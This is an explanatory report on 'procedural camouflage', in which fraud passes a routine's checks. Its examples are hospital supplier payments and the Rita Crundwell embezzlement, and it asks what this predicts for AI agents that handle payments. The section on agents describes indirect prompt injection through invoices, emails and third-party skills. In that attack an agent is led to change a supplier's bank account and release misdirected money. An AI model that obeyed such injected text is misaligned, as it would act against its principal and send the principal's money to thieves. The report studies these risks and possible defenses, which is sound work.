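# Procedural camouflage in human fraud and what it predicts for AI agents

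## How organizations pay, and what AI agents now do for them

Fraud against an organization often succeeds because the harmful step looks like part of a routine. A thief slips a false invoice in among real ones, or writes to the accounts department in a supplier's name and asks it to change the bank details on file. The organization's staff then send the money by following their normal procedure, so the thief does not have to break into anything. Some organizations now give part of their payment work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that search a mailbox or send a payment. The person or organization that delegates authority to an agent is its principal, just as an employer is the principal of an employee.

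Does this kind of fraud carry over to AI agents, which act for someone else and often follow procedures that third parties wrote? Which of organizations' defenses against it, such as dividing a task between people or calling the supposed sender of a request, still work when an agent does the task?

### One supplier payment

Suppose a hospital buys 400 boxes of examination gloves at $12 a box. Details vary, but most large organizations would handle the purchase in roughly this order.

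| Step | Who normally does it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | A ward manager asks for the gloves and a buyer in the purchasing department orders them | A numbered order for 400 boxes at $12, total $4,800 |
| Goods received | A storekeeper counts the delivery | A receipt with the quantity, the date and the storekeeper's name |
| Invoice | The supplier sends it and a clerk in accounts payable, the team that handles bills, enters it | An entry with the supplier, amount, due date and order number |
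| Three-way match | Accounting software, with a clerk to look into differences | A pass, or a hold with its reason |
| Approval | The manager whose budget pays for the gloves | The approver's name and the time |
| Payment run | One member of the finance staff prepares a batch of payments and another releases it | A payment file and the bank's confirmation |
| Reconciliation | An accountant who does not make payments | A bank statement ticked off against the hospital's books |

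The three-way match compares the invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received before anyone pays. Here all three agree on 400 boxes, so the $4,800 invoice goes forward. If the storekeeper had counted only 380, the invoice would be $240 too high, and the software would hold it until a clerk found out why. Organizations usually set a small tolerance so that a rounding difference does not hold up an invoice. Services such as consulting are harder to match because there are no goods to count, so a manager's confirmation that the work was done often replaces the storekeeper's receipt.

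The match establishes how much the hospital owes but not where the money goes. The hospital pays into the bank account listed in the supplier record, its stored entry for that supplier. A clerk creates this record when the hospital first deals with the supplier and edits it when the supplier changes banks.

The software starts the payment run on a fixed schedule, perhaps weekly. It collects every approved invoice that is due, looks up each supplier's account in the supplier record and writes a single file of instructions for the bank. The gloves may be one line among several hundred. The person who releases the file looks at the total and perhaps the largest items, and seldom opens an invoice. A single edit to the account in the supplier record therefore redirects every later payment meant for that supplier, while the orders, receipts, invoices and approvals all stay correct.

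### Preventing and detecting

An internal control is a rule or step that an organization builds into its work to prevent or expose errors and theft. The three-way match is one example. Another is segregation of duties, which divides a sensitive process so that no one party can both start and approve it. This is partly why at least six people handle the glove purchase. According to *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026), the established frameworks for internal control also emphasize authorization, information quality, monitoring and evidence.

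Preventive controls, such as the match, the manager's approval and the second person at the payment run, act before the money leaves. Detective controls look for problems after the bank has paid. One is reconciliation, in which the accountant compares the bank statement with the books. Another is an audit in which the auditor pulls fifty old payments and traces each back to its order.

Prevention can stop a fraudulent payment before the money leaves, but staff must decide with whatever documents they have that day. Whenever they stop an honest payment, a supplier waits and somebody has to sort it out. Detection can use facts that turn up later, such as a reminder from the real glove supplier that its bill is still unpaid, but by then the money may have passed through several accounts and be beyond recovery.

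Both depend on records from before and after the payment. Gong and colleagues point out that a receipt alone doesn't prove that anyone had authority to pay, and a record of the decision alone doesn't prove that the transaction was completed. The hospital needs the approval, the bank's confirmation, and a way to link them.

Most preventive controls work through checks. A check is any test, by a person or a program, that decides whether a step may go ahead. Each check covers only some features of a step. The match compares quantities and prices. The manager probably considers whether the ward needed gloves. Unless the hospital has a separate check on changes to supplier records, nobody in the sequence examines the bank account.

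### What an AI agent is

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers connect it to a program that can run a set of tools. The program sends the model its principal's instructions, the task and a description of each tool. The model replies with a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values to use with it. For example, it might search the purchasing system for the order number on the glove invoice. The program runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which then chooses its next call. This loop continues until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it.

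Ordinary accounting software also acts without a person at each step, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Alex Levine, an analyst at the research firm Gartner (2026), says that traditional automation follows fixed rules and generative AI produces content, while an agent interprets an objective, plans the steps and works across several systems. Agents appeal to organizations because they are flexible enough to handle most of the varied invoice layouts and unpredictable emails that suppliers send.

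The same flexibility exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in what the agent reads to make it do something its principal did not ask for. This can work because the principal's instructions and the supplier's invoice both reach the model as text, and the model has to work out which to obey. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, distinguish direct injection, which arrives through the agent's own user interface, from indirect injection, which sits in outside material the agent reads while working. They consider the indirect form more dangerous in automated compliance work, since such systems exist to process untrusted documents in bulk. Accounts payable is in the same position because it has to read the bills that strangers send.

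Guda and colleagues draw on an agent system they deployed to verify the identity of applicants for consumer credit. An earlier stage extracted the required fields from the raw documents and passed only those fields to the model. This reduced the risk of an attack but didn't eliminate it, because a value crafted by an attacker could still reach the model inside a field. A hospital could process invoices the same way, with the same remaining risk.

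Outsiders also write many of the procedures that agents follow. A third-party workflow is a procedure, skill, template or tool description that an agent follows but its principal did not write. Whoever built a tool often writes its description. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard released in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools, the operator of each tool server supplies the descriptions.

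A skill is a folder of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads to do a type of task. One for accounts payable might explain how to read an invoice, which records to compare and when to schedule the payment. The folder opens with a name and a short description, and the agent loads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December, and that several dozen agent products have since adopted it. Community marketplaces now hold hundreds of thousands of skills, and the major ones require no security review before publication.

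A fraudulent order to the agent would be out of place in an invoice, which is data, but a reader would expect to find orders in a skill, which, as Li and colleagues stress, consists wholly of instructions. Users typically approve a skill once, and it keeps its permissions from then on. Depending on the product that runs it, the same skill may be confined to an isolated environment or have all the access its user has on a computer.

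### The glove payment with an agent

Suppose the hospital gives an agent access to its mailbox, accounting system and bank, and asks it to deal with the week's invoices.

| Step | Outsiders' text that the agent reads | Principal's authority that it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Open the mailbox | The supplier's email and invoice, and whatever else strangers have sent | Access to the hospital's correspondence |
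| Load a skill for invoices | The whole skill, if a third party wrote it | Permission to run the skill's scripts |
| Find the order and the receipt | Very little, since hospital staff wrote both | Access to purchasing records |
| Carry out the three-way match | The figures on the invoice | Power to pass or hold a bill |
| Edit the supplier record, if the email announces a new account | The supplier's message, or a message in the supplier's name | Power to change where the money goes |
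| Approve the invoice and add it to the payment run | Nothing new | Power to commit the hospital's money |
| Release the payment | Nothing new | Access to the hospital's bank account |

The two columns meet most directly in the edit to the supplier record, where a stranger's message supplies the new account number and the agent enters it under the hospital's authority. The steps in the last two rows are less safe than they look. In a simple agent, text from earlier steps stays in the model's context, so the email and the skill can still influence the model when it approves and releases the payment. In the hospital's old routine, the person who released the payment run had never seen the email.

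The agent also holds authority that the hospital used to divide among its staff. *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026), an article from the payments news service PYMNTS, ranks this as the biggest risk of finance agents, ahead of invented figures. The article says that one agent that can create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments merges controls that companies spent decades keeping separate. This can happen without anyone choosing it. Guda and colleagues found that the service accounts their own agents used, which are logins for software, had ended up with far more permissions than any single task needed. The institution's systems for granting access were designed for human employees with job descriptions.

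The hospital need not let the agent do everything in the table. It could have the agent prepare the payment and a person release it. Gong and colleagues also propose letting the model only propose a payment, while a separate program with fixed rules decides whether that exact payment may go ahead. They argue that telling a model to follow policy cannot make the policy binding if the same model controls how payments reach the bank, and they note that agents that use tools have already shown material prompt-injection failures in benchmarks.

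### How far finance departments let agents go

Finance departments have adopted generative AI much faster than agents. According to PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (October 2026), 80% of finance teams use generative AI to manage cash flow, up from 16% a year earlier. Only 5% use agents for it, compared with 6% in 2025.

KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure. The accounting firm surveyed 1,013 senior leaders in March 2026, and 53% said their organization was scaling up agents in finance or was past that stage. Much of the gap probably comes from the question, because KPMG asked about the whole finance function, including planning and forecasting. It also surveyed large companies, with more technology and financial firms among them than in the wider economy, and it sells services for adopting AI. Neither percentage measures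 the payments that agents release, and the true figure for those is likely to be closer to the lower one.

In spring 2026, Deloitte surveyed finance chiefs in 26 countries, according to ESG Dive, about their comfort with AI agents. While 77% were comfortable with agents making some decisions on their own, only 14% were comfortable with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions.

Payment is nonetheless among the first jobs that agents get. The trade publication CTMfile lists paying pre-approved invoices as an early use of agents in corporate treasury, the department that manages a company's cash. Gartner's Levine advises beginning with contained work where errors are visible and reversible, but a mistaken bank transfer to a stranger's account is often neither visible nor reversible.

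US banks have little official guidance specific to agents. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators revised their guidance on the risks of the models banks use. Guda and colleagues report that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks must govern their agents under their general risk management.

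## What procedural camouflage is

If a thief gets the account number changed in the glove supplier's record, the fraudulent payment passes every check in the hospital's routine. The account number is the only difference from an honest payment, and none of the checks uses it.

Procedural camouflage means making a harmful step match a legitimate routine in every feature that people checking the routine look at. A routine is a repeated sequence of steps that an organization treats as normal. A step is harmful here if the principal would have refused it had they known the facts. A feature is anything a check could take into account, such as the amount, the supplier's name or the tone of an email. The step only has to match the features that affect the decision, which may be fewer than the rulebook lists. For example, a manager who approves invoices without opening them checks little more than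 the total on the screen.

Whether something is camouflaged therefore depends on the check. The redirected glove payment passes the three-way match but would fail if somebody compared the account with the one used last month. Animal mimicry works the same way. The spider-tailed viper's tail looks only roughly like a spider, but that is enough to lure birds. Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, conclude from such cases that only the intended observer has to find a copy similar to the original.

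Procedural camouflage also requires that someone arranged the match on purpose. If the real supplier sends the same bill twice by mistake, the second copy may get through for the same reason, but it isn't camouflage.

The phrase "procedural camouflage" does not seem to have a settled use in research on fraud or AI. It appears in computer graphics, where "procedural" means generated by an algorithm. Adobe's *Chapter 3* presents more than 30 of these camouflage patterns for designers. The idea discussed in this report has older sources in criminology and the theory of trust.

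### Where the idea comes from

Criminologists who study opportunities for crime look for a suitable target with no one guarding it. Benson and Simpson (2009), in *White-collar crime*, applied this approach to crimes committed in the course of business. Benson (2016), in *Situational Crime Prevention and White-Collar Crime*, argues that the approach needs to be adapted for white-collar crime because such crime has three features that street crime usually lacks. The offender has legitimate access to the target, is physically separated from the victim, and acts with a "superficial appearance of legitimacy".

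An accounts clerk who enters a false invoice fits all three of Benson's features. The clerk logs in with a valid password, never meets anyone who loses money, and makes an entry that looks like the hundred before it. An outsider who emails the clerk has no legitimate access and has to rely on the clerk's. Procedural camouflage is a narrower version of the third feature, since it specifies to whom the act looks legitimate and in what respects.

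Benson also divides the deception in white-collar crime into embellishing, mimicking, and concealment with conspiracy, and gives insider trading as the example of mimicking. An order for 1,000 shares from someone who has seen unpublished results may look exactly like an honest investor's order. The trader's knowledge makes it a crime, but the order form doesn't record that knowledge.

Other criminologists have studied the sequence of steps in a crime. Derek Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science in *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994). A script is a person's knowledge of the steps in a familiar activity, such as entering a restaurant, waiting for a table, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Cornish divided crimes into scenes in the same way so that anyone trying to prevent them could look for a place to intervene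 in each one. Professional car thieves, for example, steal a car, conceal it, disguise it, market it and dispose of it. If they know two ways to do each step, they can combine them in 32 ways.

Cornish noted that crime scripts, unlike restaurant scripts, run in a hostile environment, and that the other people in them may be "reluctant or unwitting participants". Frauds on a payment routine avoid much of this hostility. The thief performs a few scenes, such as learning a supplier's name and sending a message. The victim's own staff perform the rest from their own script, with software, schedules and colleagues set up to help them finish. Ekblom and Gill (2015), in *Rewriting the Script*, objected that the concept Cornish borrowed was unclear and too narrow for the research built on it. Their objection matters less here because the argument depends only on the order of the steps, not on how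 people remember them.

Neither line of work explains why some features are easier to copy than others. Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, who studied how people decide whom to trust, offered an explanation in 2001. Nobody can observe honesty or identity directly, so people rely on signs of them, such as a face, a signature or an accent. They must then judge whether the sign is genuine. Bacharach and Gambetta define a mimic as someone who deliberately displays a sign without having the property it indicates. They treat hiding a telltale sign as a special case of mimicry, because people also treat the absence of a bad sign as a sign.

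A sign separates honest people from impostors if an honest person gains more from being believed than the sign costs to display, and an impostor gains less than it costs to fake. The supplier's letterhead meets only the first condition, because a thief can copy it in minutes and stands to collect $4,800. A feature that is free for the real supplier but costly for a thief meets both. Callback verification, which confirms a request through contact details held beforehand, is meant to provide such a feature. Whether a sign meets the conditions also depends on the size of the prize, so one that costs $10,000 to fake protects a $4,800 payment but not a $480,000 one.

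### How much a check can catch

A harmful step can match legitimate ones closely or loosely, and the closeness of the match limits how well any check can perform. A check's detection rate is the share of harmful steps that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of legitimate steps that it wrongly flags. Let H(x) be the share of harmful steps that show a particular combination of features x, and L(x) the share of legitimate steps that show it. Then, for any check that uses only those features:

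detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |H(x) − L(x)|

The sum runs over all combinations of features. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between harmful and legitimate steps. It is 0 when every combination is equally common in both groups and 1 when the groups share no combinations.

Flagging a combination x adds H(x) to the detection rate and L(x) to the false alarm rate, so it adds H(x) − L(x) to the gap between them. The gap is therefore widest when a check flags exactly the combinations that are more common among harmful steps, and it then equals the sum of the positive differences. Since H and L each add up to 1, the positive and negative differences cancel, so the positive ones add up to half the sum of |H(x) − L(x)| over all combinations.

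The figures in this example are invented for illustration.

| Feature | Honest invoices that have it | Fraudulent invoices that have it | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known supplier name and normal amount | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Bank account confirmed with the supplier | 99% | 2% | 0.97 |

Suppose the hospital receives 10,000 invoices, of which 20 are fraudulent. If it holds every invoice with an unknown name or an unusual amount, it stops 2 frauds and 499 honest bills. If it holds every invoice whose account the supplier has not confirmed, it stops 19 or 20 frauds and about 100 honest bills. Even the second check holds about five honest bills for each fraud, because fraud is rare. The distance measures how well a feature separates the two groups, but the work of checking held invoices also depends on how common fraud is.

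The limit applies to every checker that uses the same features, whether an experienced clerk, a program or an AI agent. A stricter threshold catches more fraud only by holding more honest bills, and the share of fraud caught cannot exceed the share of honest bills held by more than the distance. When the distance is 0, a check does no better than picking steps at random. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) recounts such a check in one of the psychologist Ellen Langer's favorite anecdotes. A cashier noticed that Langer's credit card was unsigned and had her sign it. The cashier then compared that signature with the one she had just put on the receipt, although a thief's two signatures would also have matched.

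Features that reveal nothing separately can reveal a lot together. Suppose half of a company's honest invoices are in dollars with a US bank account and half are in euros with a European one. Fraudulent invoices have the same even split of currencies and of accounts, but thieves pair them at random. The distance between honest and fraudulent invoices is 0 for currency alone and 0 for account location alone. For the two features together it is 0.5, because half the fraudulent invoices have a combination that no honest invoice has. Adding a feature can never reduce the distance, though it may not increase it.

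The percentages for fraudulent invoices would change in practice. Thieves who find out which features a check uses will copy the easy ones, and the distance on those features will shrink toward 0. Only features that are hard to copy keep their value, which connects the bound to Bacharach and Gambetta's two conditions. Any estimate from past cases is also likely to be too high, since it leaves out the frauds that nobody noticed, which probably matched best.

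*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models mimicry as a game in which the amount of mimicry and the effort to detect it depend on each other. In equilibrium, the rate of mimicry depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences. A simpler calculation helps show why. Suppose checking a change of bank details costs $10 in staff time and catches 90% of frauds, each of which would cost $4,800. Checking saves money only if more than about one change in 430 is fraudulent, since 10 ÷ (0.9 × 4,800) is about 0.0023. Below that rate, staff save money by approving changes without checking, which attracts thieves again. Above it, they check, and fraud becomes less attractive. The thief's profit does not affect this threshold. Real staff may not adjust so precisely, because they seldom know the current rate of fraud.

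### Forgery, cover-ups, threats and missing checks

Forgery, or making a false document, is one way to camouflage a step. A thief may not need it, since an employee with real authority can approve a payment to an accomplice without forging anything. It also may not be enough, because even a well-forged invoice from an unknown company for $9 million of gloves doesn't resemble the hospital's normal payments.

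Someone who takes cash from a drawer and later alters the books is concealing a theft that never went through any check. A camouflaged payment passes the checks when it is made, and the books may correctly record the amount the hospital paid, the date and the invoice, even though the payment was fraudulent. Many frauds use camouflage to get the money out and concealment to get through the audit.

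Cornish describes the other people in a crime as reluctant or unwitting, which matches the difference between coercion and camouflage. A clerk who releases a payment under threat knows that it is wrong, whereas one who releases a camouflaged payment does not know and would stop on learning the facts. The same payment can involve both, because the frightened clerk's instruction looks like an ordinary transfer to the bank that receives it.

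A missing check is harder to separate from camouflage, since the thief in the glove case succeeds because nobody examines the account. But the payment still has to pass the match and the manager's approval, and a cruder attempt, such as a bill for gloves that nobody ordered, would fail there. If a company pays every bill without looking, thieves don't need camouflage. The term is useful only where at least one check would have stopped a cruder version of the same fraud.

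### A genuine order to do harm

Suppose the hospital's finance director orders a clerk to pay $40,000 to a consulting firm that the director secretly owns. The order is genuine, and the director will confirm it if the clerk calls. The payment is still camouflaged, because it matches an honest one on everything the clerk can examine. The clerk's principal is the hospital, which would have refused the payment if it had known who owned the firm, so confirming who gave an order does not establish that the order serves the principal.

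If the director admits owning the firm and the clerk pays it anyway to keep their job, the payment is not camouflaged from the clerk, who knows the order is wrong and obeys it. The payment may still look normal to an auditor.

The definition excludes a third variant, in which the principal has authorized the harmful act. If the hospital's board, fully informed, decides to pay all its suppliers 90 days late, the clerk who carries out the policy may ruin a small supplier. The policy may well be wrong, but nothing about it is disguised.

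### The photocopier experiment

Langer's best-known experiment, reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), is often cited as evidence that people will agree to a request if it comes with anything in the form of a reason. Experimenters asked 120 adults who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university to let them go first. They gave some people no reason, others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favor counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person.

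| Reason given | Agreed to a small favor | Agreed to a large favor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% of 15 people | 24% of 25 |
| Empty | 93% of 15 | 24% of 25 |
| Real | 94% of 16 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people asked for a small favor followed a script of agreeing if they were given any reason. When the favor was large, people seemed to consider how good the reason was, although that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

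The researchers staged the request to see who would agree, but granting it did nobody any real harm, so the experiment was not an example of procedural camouflage. It is relevant to the definition because it concerns which features of a request a human check uses. If a clerk checks only that a reason was given, any reason a thief gives will satisfy the check, even a bad one.

The evidence for that is thin. As the statistics blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) points out, the striking result comes from two groups of 15, which differ by 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. With small and large favors combined, the real reason got more agreement (62.5%) than the empty one (50%) or no reason (37.5%). The experimenter also knew the hypothesis in half of the sessions.

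Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), did not reproduce the result. In its first study, of 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter's reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was feeling really sick, so they must have been listening to the content. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular version of the finding, that the word "because" is enough to get people to agree.

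A less famous experiment in the same 1978 paper comes closer to office fraud. The researchers collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that 68% were unsigned requests. They then sent 40 secretaries a memo whose only instruction was to return it to Room 238, which did not exist. Nine of the ten who got it as an unsigned request sent it back, as did 60% of the thirty who got it in a less usual form. Matching the local style seems to have helped, though with only ten people in the first group, one secretary changes the result by ten percentage points.

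Langer and colleagues allowed that people might have been thinking about something other than what the researchers expected, rather than not thinking at all. A secretary could reasonably have decided that returning an odd memo was quicker than asking about it. The explanation makes no difference to a thief, because in both cases the memo's content did not affect the decision. It does matter for prevention, since reminding staff to pay attention might help those who are not thinking but would do little for those who have decided that asking isn't worth the trouble.

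### Does every deception fit?

One could object that the definition is too broad to explain anything because it covers every successful deception. Artiga and Paternotte's theory supports this objection. They argue that all deception is a kind of mimicry, in which something partly copies the real thing and has the function of producing the same state of mind, but falsely. Their examples include stick insects, which copy twigs, and Bill Clinton's denial of an affair, which copied what an honest speaker would have said. If every lie copies an honest statement, procedural camouflage could be just another name for lying.

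Many deceptions succeed without resembling a routine. An email from a stranger about an unclaimed inheritance appeals to the reader because it is extraordinary. A caller may invent an emergency to persuade a clerk to skip the usual approvals, but both know that skipping them is irregular. Neither fraud is procedural camouflage, because neither matches a routine on the features that people check.

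The objection is stronger for frauds that did pass a check. Anyone can say afterwards that the fraud must have matched on whatever features the check used, and no evidence could contradict that. To avoid this circular reasoning, an investigator has to establish which features the check used from evidence other than the fraud's success, such as the written procedure and observation of staff at work. The idea then makes predictions that could fail. Training clerks to study letterheads more closely should do little to stop fraud, while adding one feature that is hard to copy should stop much more of it. Thieves who know the routine should also succeed more often than those who don't. If most successful frauds turned out to have obvious mismatches on features that staff did examine, fear or deference would explain them better than camouflage.

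## Embezzlement: harm done with real authority

An employee who can already approve invoices or sign checks can take the hospital's money without imitating anyone, while an outsider has to pose as somebody such as the glove supplier. Embezzlement is the misuse of access that an organization properly granted. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Embezzlement*, an archived page of guidance for prosecutors, gives the Supreme Court's 1895 definition, which covers people who fraudulently take property that its owner entrusted to them or that came to them lawfully. An embezzler first receives the property lawfully, while someone who commits larceny, or ordinary theft, already intends to steal when taking it.

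An embezzler's entries are valid in form. The password and signature are genuine, and the embezzler has the authority to make that kind of payment. A check that tests only identity and authority can work correctly and still pass a fraudulent payment, because honest and fraudulent payments do not differ on either.

### Cressey on why trusted people steal

In *Other people's money*, which has influenced criminologists ever since, Cressey (1953) argued that people violate a position of trust when three conditions come together. They have a financial problem they feel unable to share, they realize their position offers a way to solve it, and they find a description of the act that lets them go on thinking of themselves as trustworthy. Some tell themselves that they are only borrowing, but the U.S. Department of Justice notes that intending to return the money is no defense.

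*Looking Back at Other People's Money* (Klenowski and Copes, 2013) tested Cressey's account in interviews with 25 men in federal prison for crimes they committed through their work. About half mentioned no problem of the kind Cressey described, but the interviews strongly supported his third condition.

All three conditions concern the thief, so they don't explain why nobody stopped the payments. Cressey (1952), in *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, had already asked some 125 prisoners how they learned their methods, and found that they used the skills their jobs required. All but one said that anyone in the same position could have done it as easily. An accountant among them pointed out that students learn how to embezzle when accounting courses teach them to detect embezzlement.

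This fits procedural camouflage, but it leaves out the people on the other side of the transaction. Many of the prisoners said they had succeeded because they got on well with the people who should have checked their work. Cressey set this aside because he did not consider good relations a technique. Interviews with thieves also can't establish what their supervisors and auditors examined. To learn that, it helps to have a case where investigators and lawyers later reviewed the records of the checks as well as the thefts.

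### Rita Crundwell's secret account

Dixon, Illinois, is a city of about 15,700 people. Rita Crundwell joined its finance department in 1970, while in high school, and became comptroller and treasurer in 1983. She stole $53.7 million from the city over two decades, according to *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years* (U.S. Attorney's Office).

On December 18, 1990, Crundwell opened a bank account in the name of the City of Dixon and "RSCDA", short for Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account. The city had no such account, though it did have a real Capital Development Fund. The check at this stage was the bank's procedure for opening accounts. According to *Fraud in Dixon Illinois*, a teaching case from Auburn University (Sawayda, 2015), the procedure called for a second person and a city resolution, but Crundwell opened the account with neither. That left only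 the city's name and a genuine city officer to support the application.

The next check came when Crundwell moved money toward the account. Tax revenue from the state arrived in a money market account at a different bank. *Criminal Complaint* (Garry, 2012), the sworn affidavit of the FBI agent on the case, describes how Crundwell phoned that bank's staff and told them how much to wire and where. Between September 2011 and February 2012, they wired $3,039,000 on her instructions. The staff could check the caller's authority and the name on the receiving account, and both were genuine, since Crundwell was the comptroller and every receiving account belonged to the city.

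Crundwell wrote checks from the Capital Development Fund payable only to "Treasurer" and deposited them in the secret account. The bank could check the payee on these checks, and a former manager there said they should have named the City of Dixon or its treasurer, according to Sawayda. A former branch manager acknowledged in a deposition that the bank had not followed reasonable commercial standards with the account (Claims Journal, 2013). The vague payee probably helped her with both the bank and the auditors, because a teller could take "Treasurer" to mean Dixon's own treasurer, who was making the deposit, while an auditor could take it to mean the state's treasurer.

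The money moved as follows on one day, September 8, 2009.

| Movement | Amount | How it looked in the city's records |
|---|---|---|
| Checks from two city accounts into the Capital Development Fund | $150,000 and $200,000 | Transfers between city accounts |
| Check from that fund to "Treasurer", deposited in the secret account | $350,000 | A payment to the State of Illinois for a sewer project, with an invoice |
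| Check from the secret account to Crundwell's horse business | $225,000 | Nothing, unless somebody saw the secret account's statement |

A week earlier, Crundwell had written a $225,000 check for a horse named Pizzazzy Lady, and the check would not have cleared without the day's last deposit. The state had done no such sewer project. The invoice was one of 159 that Crundwell made up to show the auditors.

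Crundwell's thefts grew from $181,000 in 1991 to $5.8 million in 2008. During the last six years they averaged 28% of the city's budget, according to Justia's *United States v. Crundwell* (2013), so city officials could hardly have missed the shortfall. The check on this was the budget meeting, where Crundwell blamed the economy and late payments from the state. Council members and department heads could judge whether her explanation sounded plausible, but to test it, somebody would have had to compare the state's payments with the city's deposits. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Pleads Guilty to Federal Fraud Charge* (2012) states that Crundwell handled all of the city's finances.

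She also had an explanation for her wealth on a salary of $80,000. According to CPA Practice Advisor (2013), she told people she sold show horses, sometimes for $400,000 or more. Mayor James Burke told the Associated Press (2012) he had felt uneasy about her money but had nothing definite to act on.

The secret account's statements showed the personal spending. Crundwell kept others from reading them by collecting the city's mail herself. When she was away, a relative or a colleague picked it up and set aside her mail, including those statements. This was concealment because it prevented a check from taking place.

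Crundwell could order a transfer, sign the check, supply the invoice and receive the bank statement. In the hospital, only an AI agent with access to the mailbox, accounts and bank would hold a similar range of powers.

### Why the annual audits passed

Dixon had an audit every year, by the firm now called CliftonLarsonAllen until 2005 and then by a smaller firm from a nearby town. The auditors checked payments against supporting documents. The $350,000 payment had an invoice for the right amount, apparently from the state, and that seems to have been enough for the auditors.

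The auditors could have checked whether the work had been done. Shaw Local's *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013) reports that two former members of the audit team testified in depositions that the firm did not verify the projects on the false invoices. Devon Bruce, the city's lawyer, argued that the auditors could have visited the supposed projects, read the minutes of council meetings or called the state's transportation department. Crundwell could write an invoice on her own, but she couldn't fake a completed sewer project or a council debate about it.

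The invoices were poor copies. According to Sawayda, they lacked the state's logo and a contact's phone number, some misspelled the word "section", and one was dated November 31. These errors are a problem for an explanation based on camouflage. If the auditors read the invoices closely and accepted them anyway, trust in Crundwell explains more than the invoices' resemblance to real ones. If the auditors only confirmed that each payment had an invoice, the errors didn't matter, because the invoices matched honest ones on every feature the auditors used.

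The evidence is consistent with both explanations. The depositions indicate a shallow check, but the auditors also had reasons to be lenient. CPA Practice Advisor reported that the firm did the city's monthly bookkeeping and some of its payroll. It was also Crundwell's personal accountant, and she had friends there and had played on its softball team. Like Cressey's prisoners, she was on good terms with the people who should have checked her work. The auditors may have checked shallowly because they trusted her, which would make the two explanations hard to separate.

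The firm's defense that auditors examine only a sample of payments is weak for a fraud that lasted twenty years. Crundwell made about eight false invoices a year. Suppose the city received 4,000 invoices a year and the auditors picked 50 at random. They would have had about a 10% chance of drawing a false one in any one year, but about an 87% chance of drawing at least one in twenty years. Auditors also tend to pick large payments, which would have raised the odds. The firm's other argument, that the kind of audit it performed did not require extra tests for fraud, is harder to dismiss. It means the city may have relied on the audit for something the auditors had never agreed to do.

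According to documents that Bruce filed in court, the auditors asked the bank for all of the city's accounts, which could have exposed the fraud, but the bank left out the secret one. Bruce was suing both the bank and the auditors at the time, and the case settled in September 2013 before a trial could test this claim. Of the $40 million settlement, CliftonLarsonAllen paid $35.15 million, the bank $3.85 million and the smaller audit firm $1 million. The bank admitted no liability, and CliftonLarsonAllen's chief executive spoke of a shared responsibility.

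### The colleague who asked for every account

In 2011 Crundwell took twelve weeks of unpaid vacation on top of her four paid weeks. City clerk Kathe Swanson covered for her that fall. Crundwell normally told Swanson which bank statements to request, but this time Swanson was in a hurry and, according to Sawayda, asked the bank for all of them.

The statement for the secret account listed three deposits in September, totaling $785,000, and 84 checks. Swanson had never heard of the account, and neither had Burke when she took the statement to him. None of the withdrawals seemed related to the city. Burke went to the FBI, which spent about five months building a case before arresting Crundwell in April 2012. Garry later traced $30.2 million that went into the account from July 2006 onward and could link only six payments from it, worth $153,746, to city business.

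The routine had left it to Crundwell to say which accounts existed in the city's name. Swanson's request got that information from the bank instead, so she did not need to spot a false invoice. The discovery still owed a good deal to luck. If Bruce's account is right, the auditors had asked the same bank much the same question and got an incomplete answer.

### 2,402 cases from fraud examiners

Crundwell's case was extreme. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), gives the broadest recent picture of occupational fraud, which is fraud that people commit against the organization they work for. From July to September 2025, the ACFE surveyed its certified examiners online and asked each to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure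 who committed the fraud. Of 10,276 responses, 2,402 were usable. They covered 143 countries and territories, but 43% of the cases with a known region came from the United States and Canada.

The median loss was $104,000, and Crundwell took more than 500 times that. The mean was $1,457,000, 14 times the median, because a minority of losses were very large. One case in five cost at least $1 million, while a quarter cost $22,000 or less. The ACFE capped the largest 2.5% of losses at the 97.5th percentile, so the uncapped mean would probably be higher.

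A typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. A third were detected within six months, with a median loss of $40,000. The 5% that lasted more than five years had a median loss of $1,115,000.

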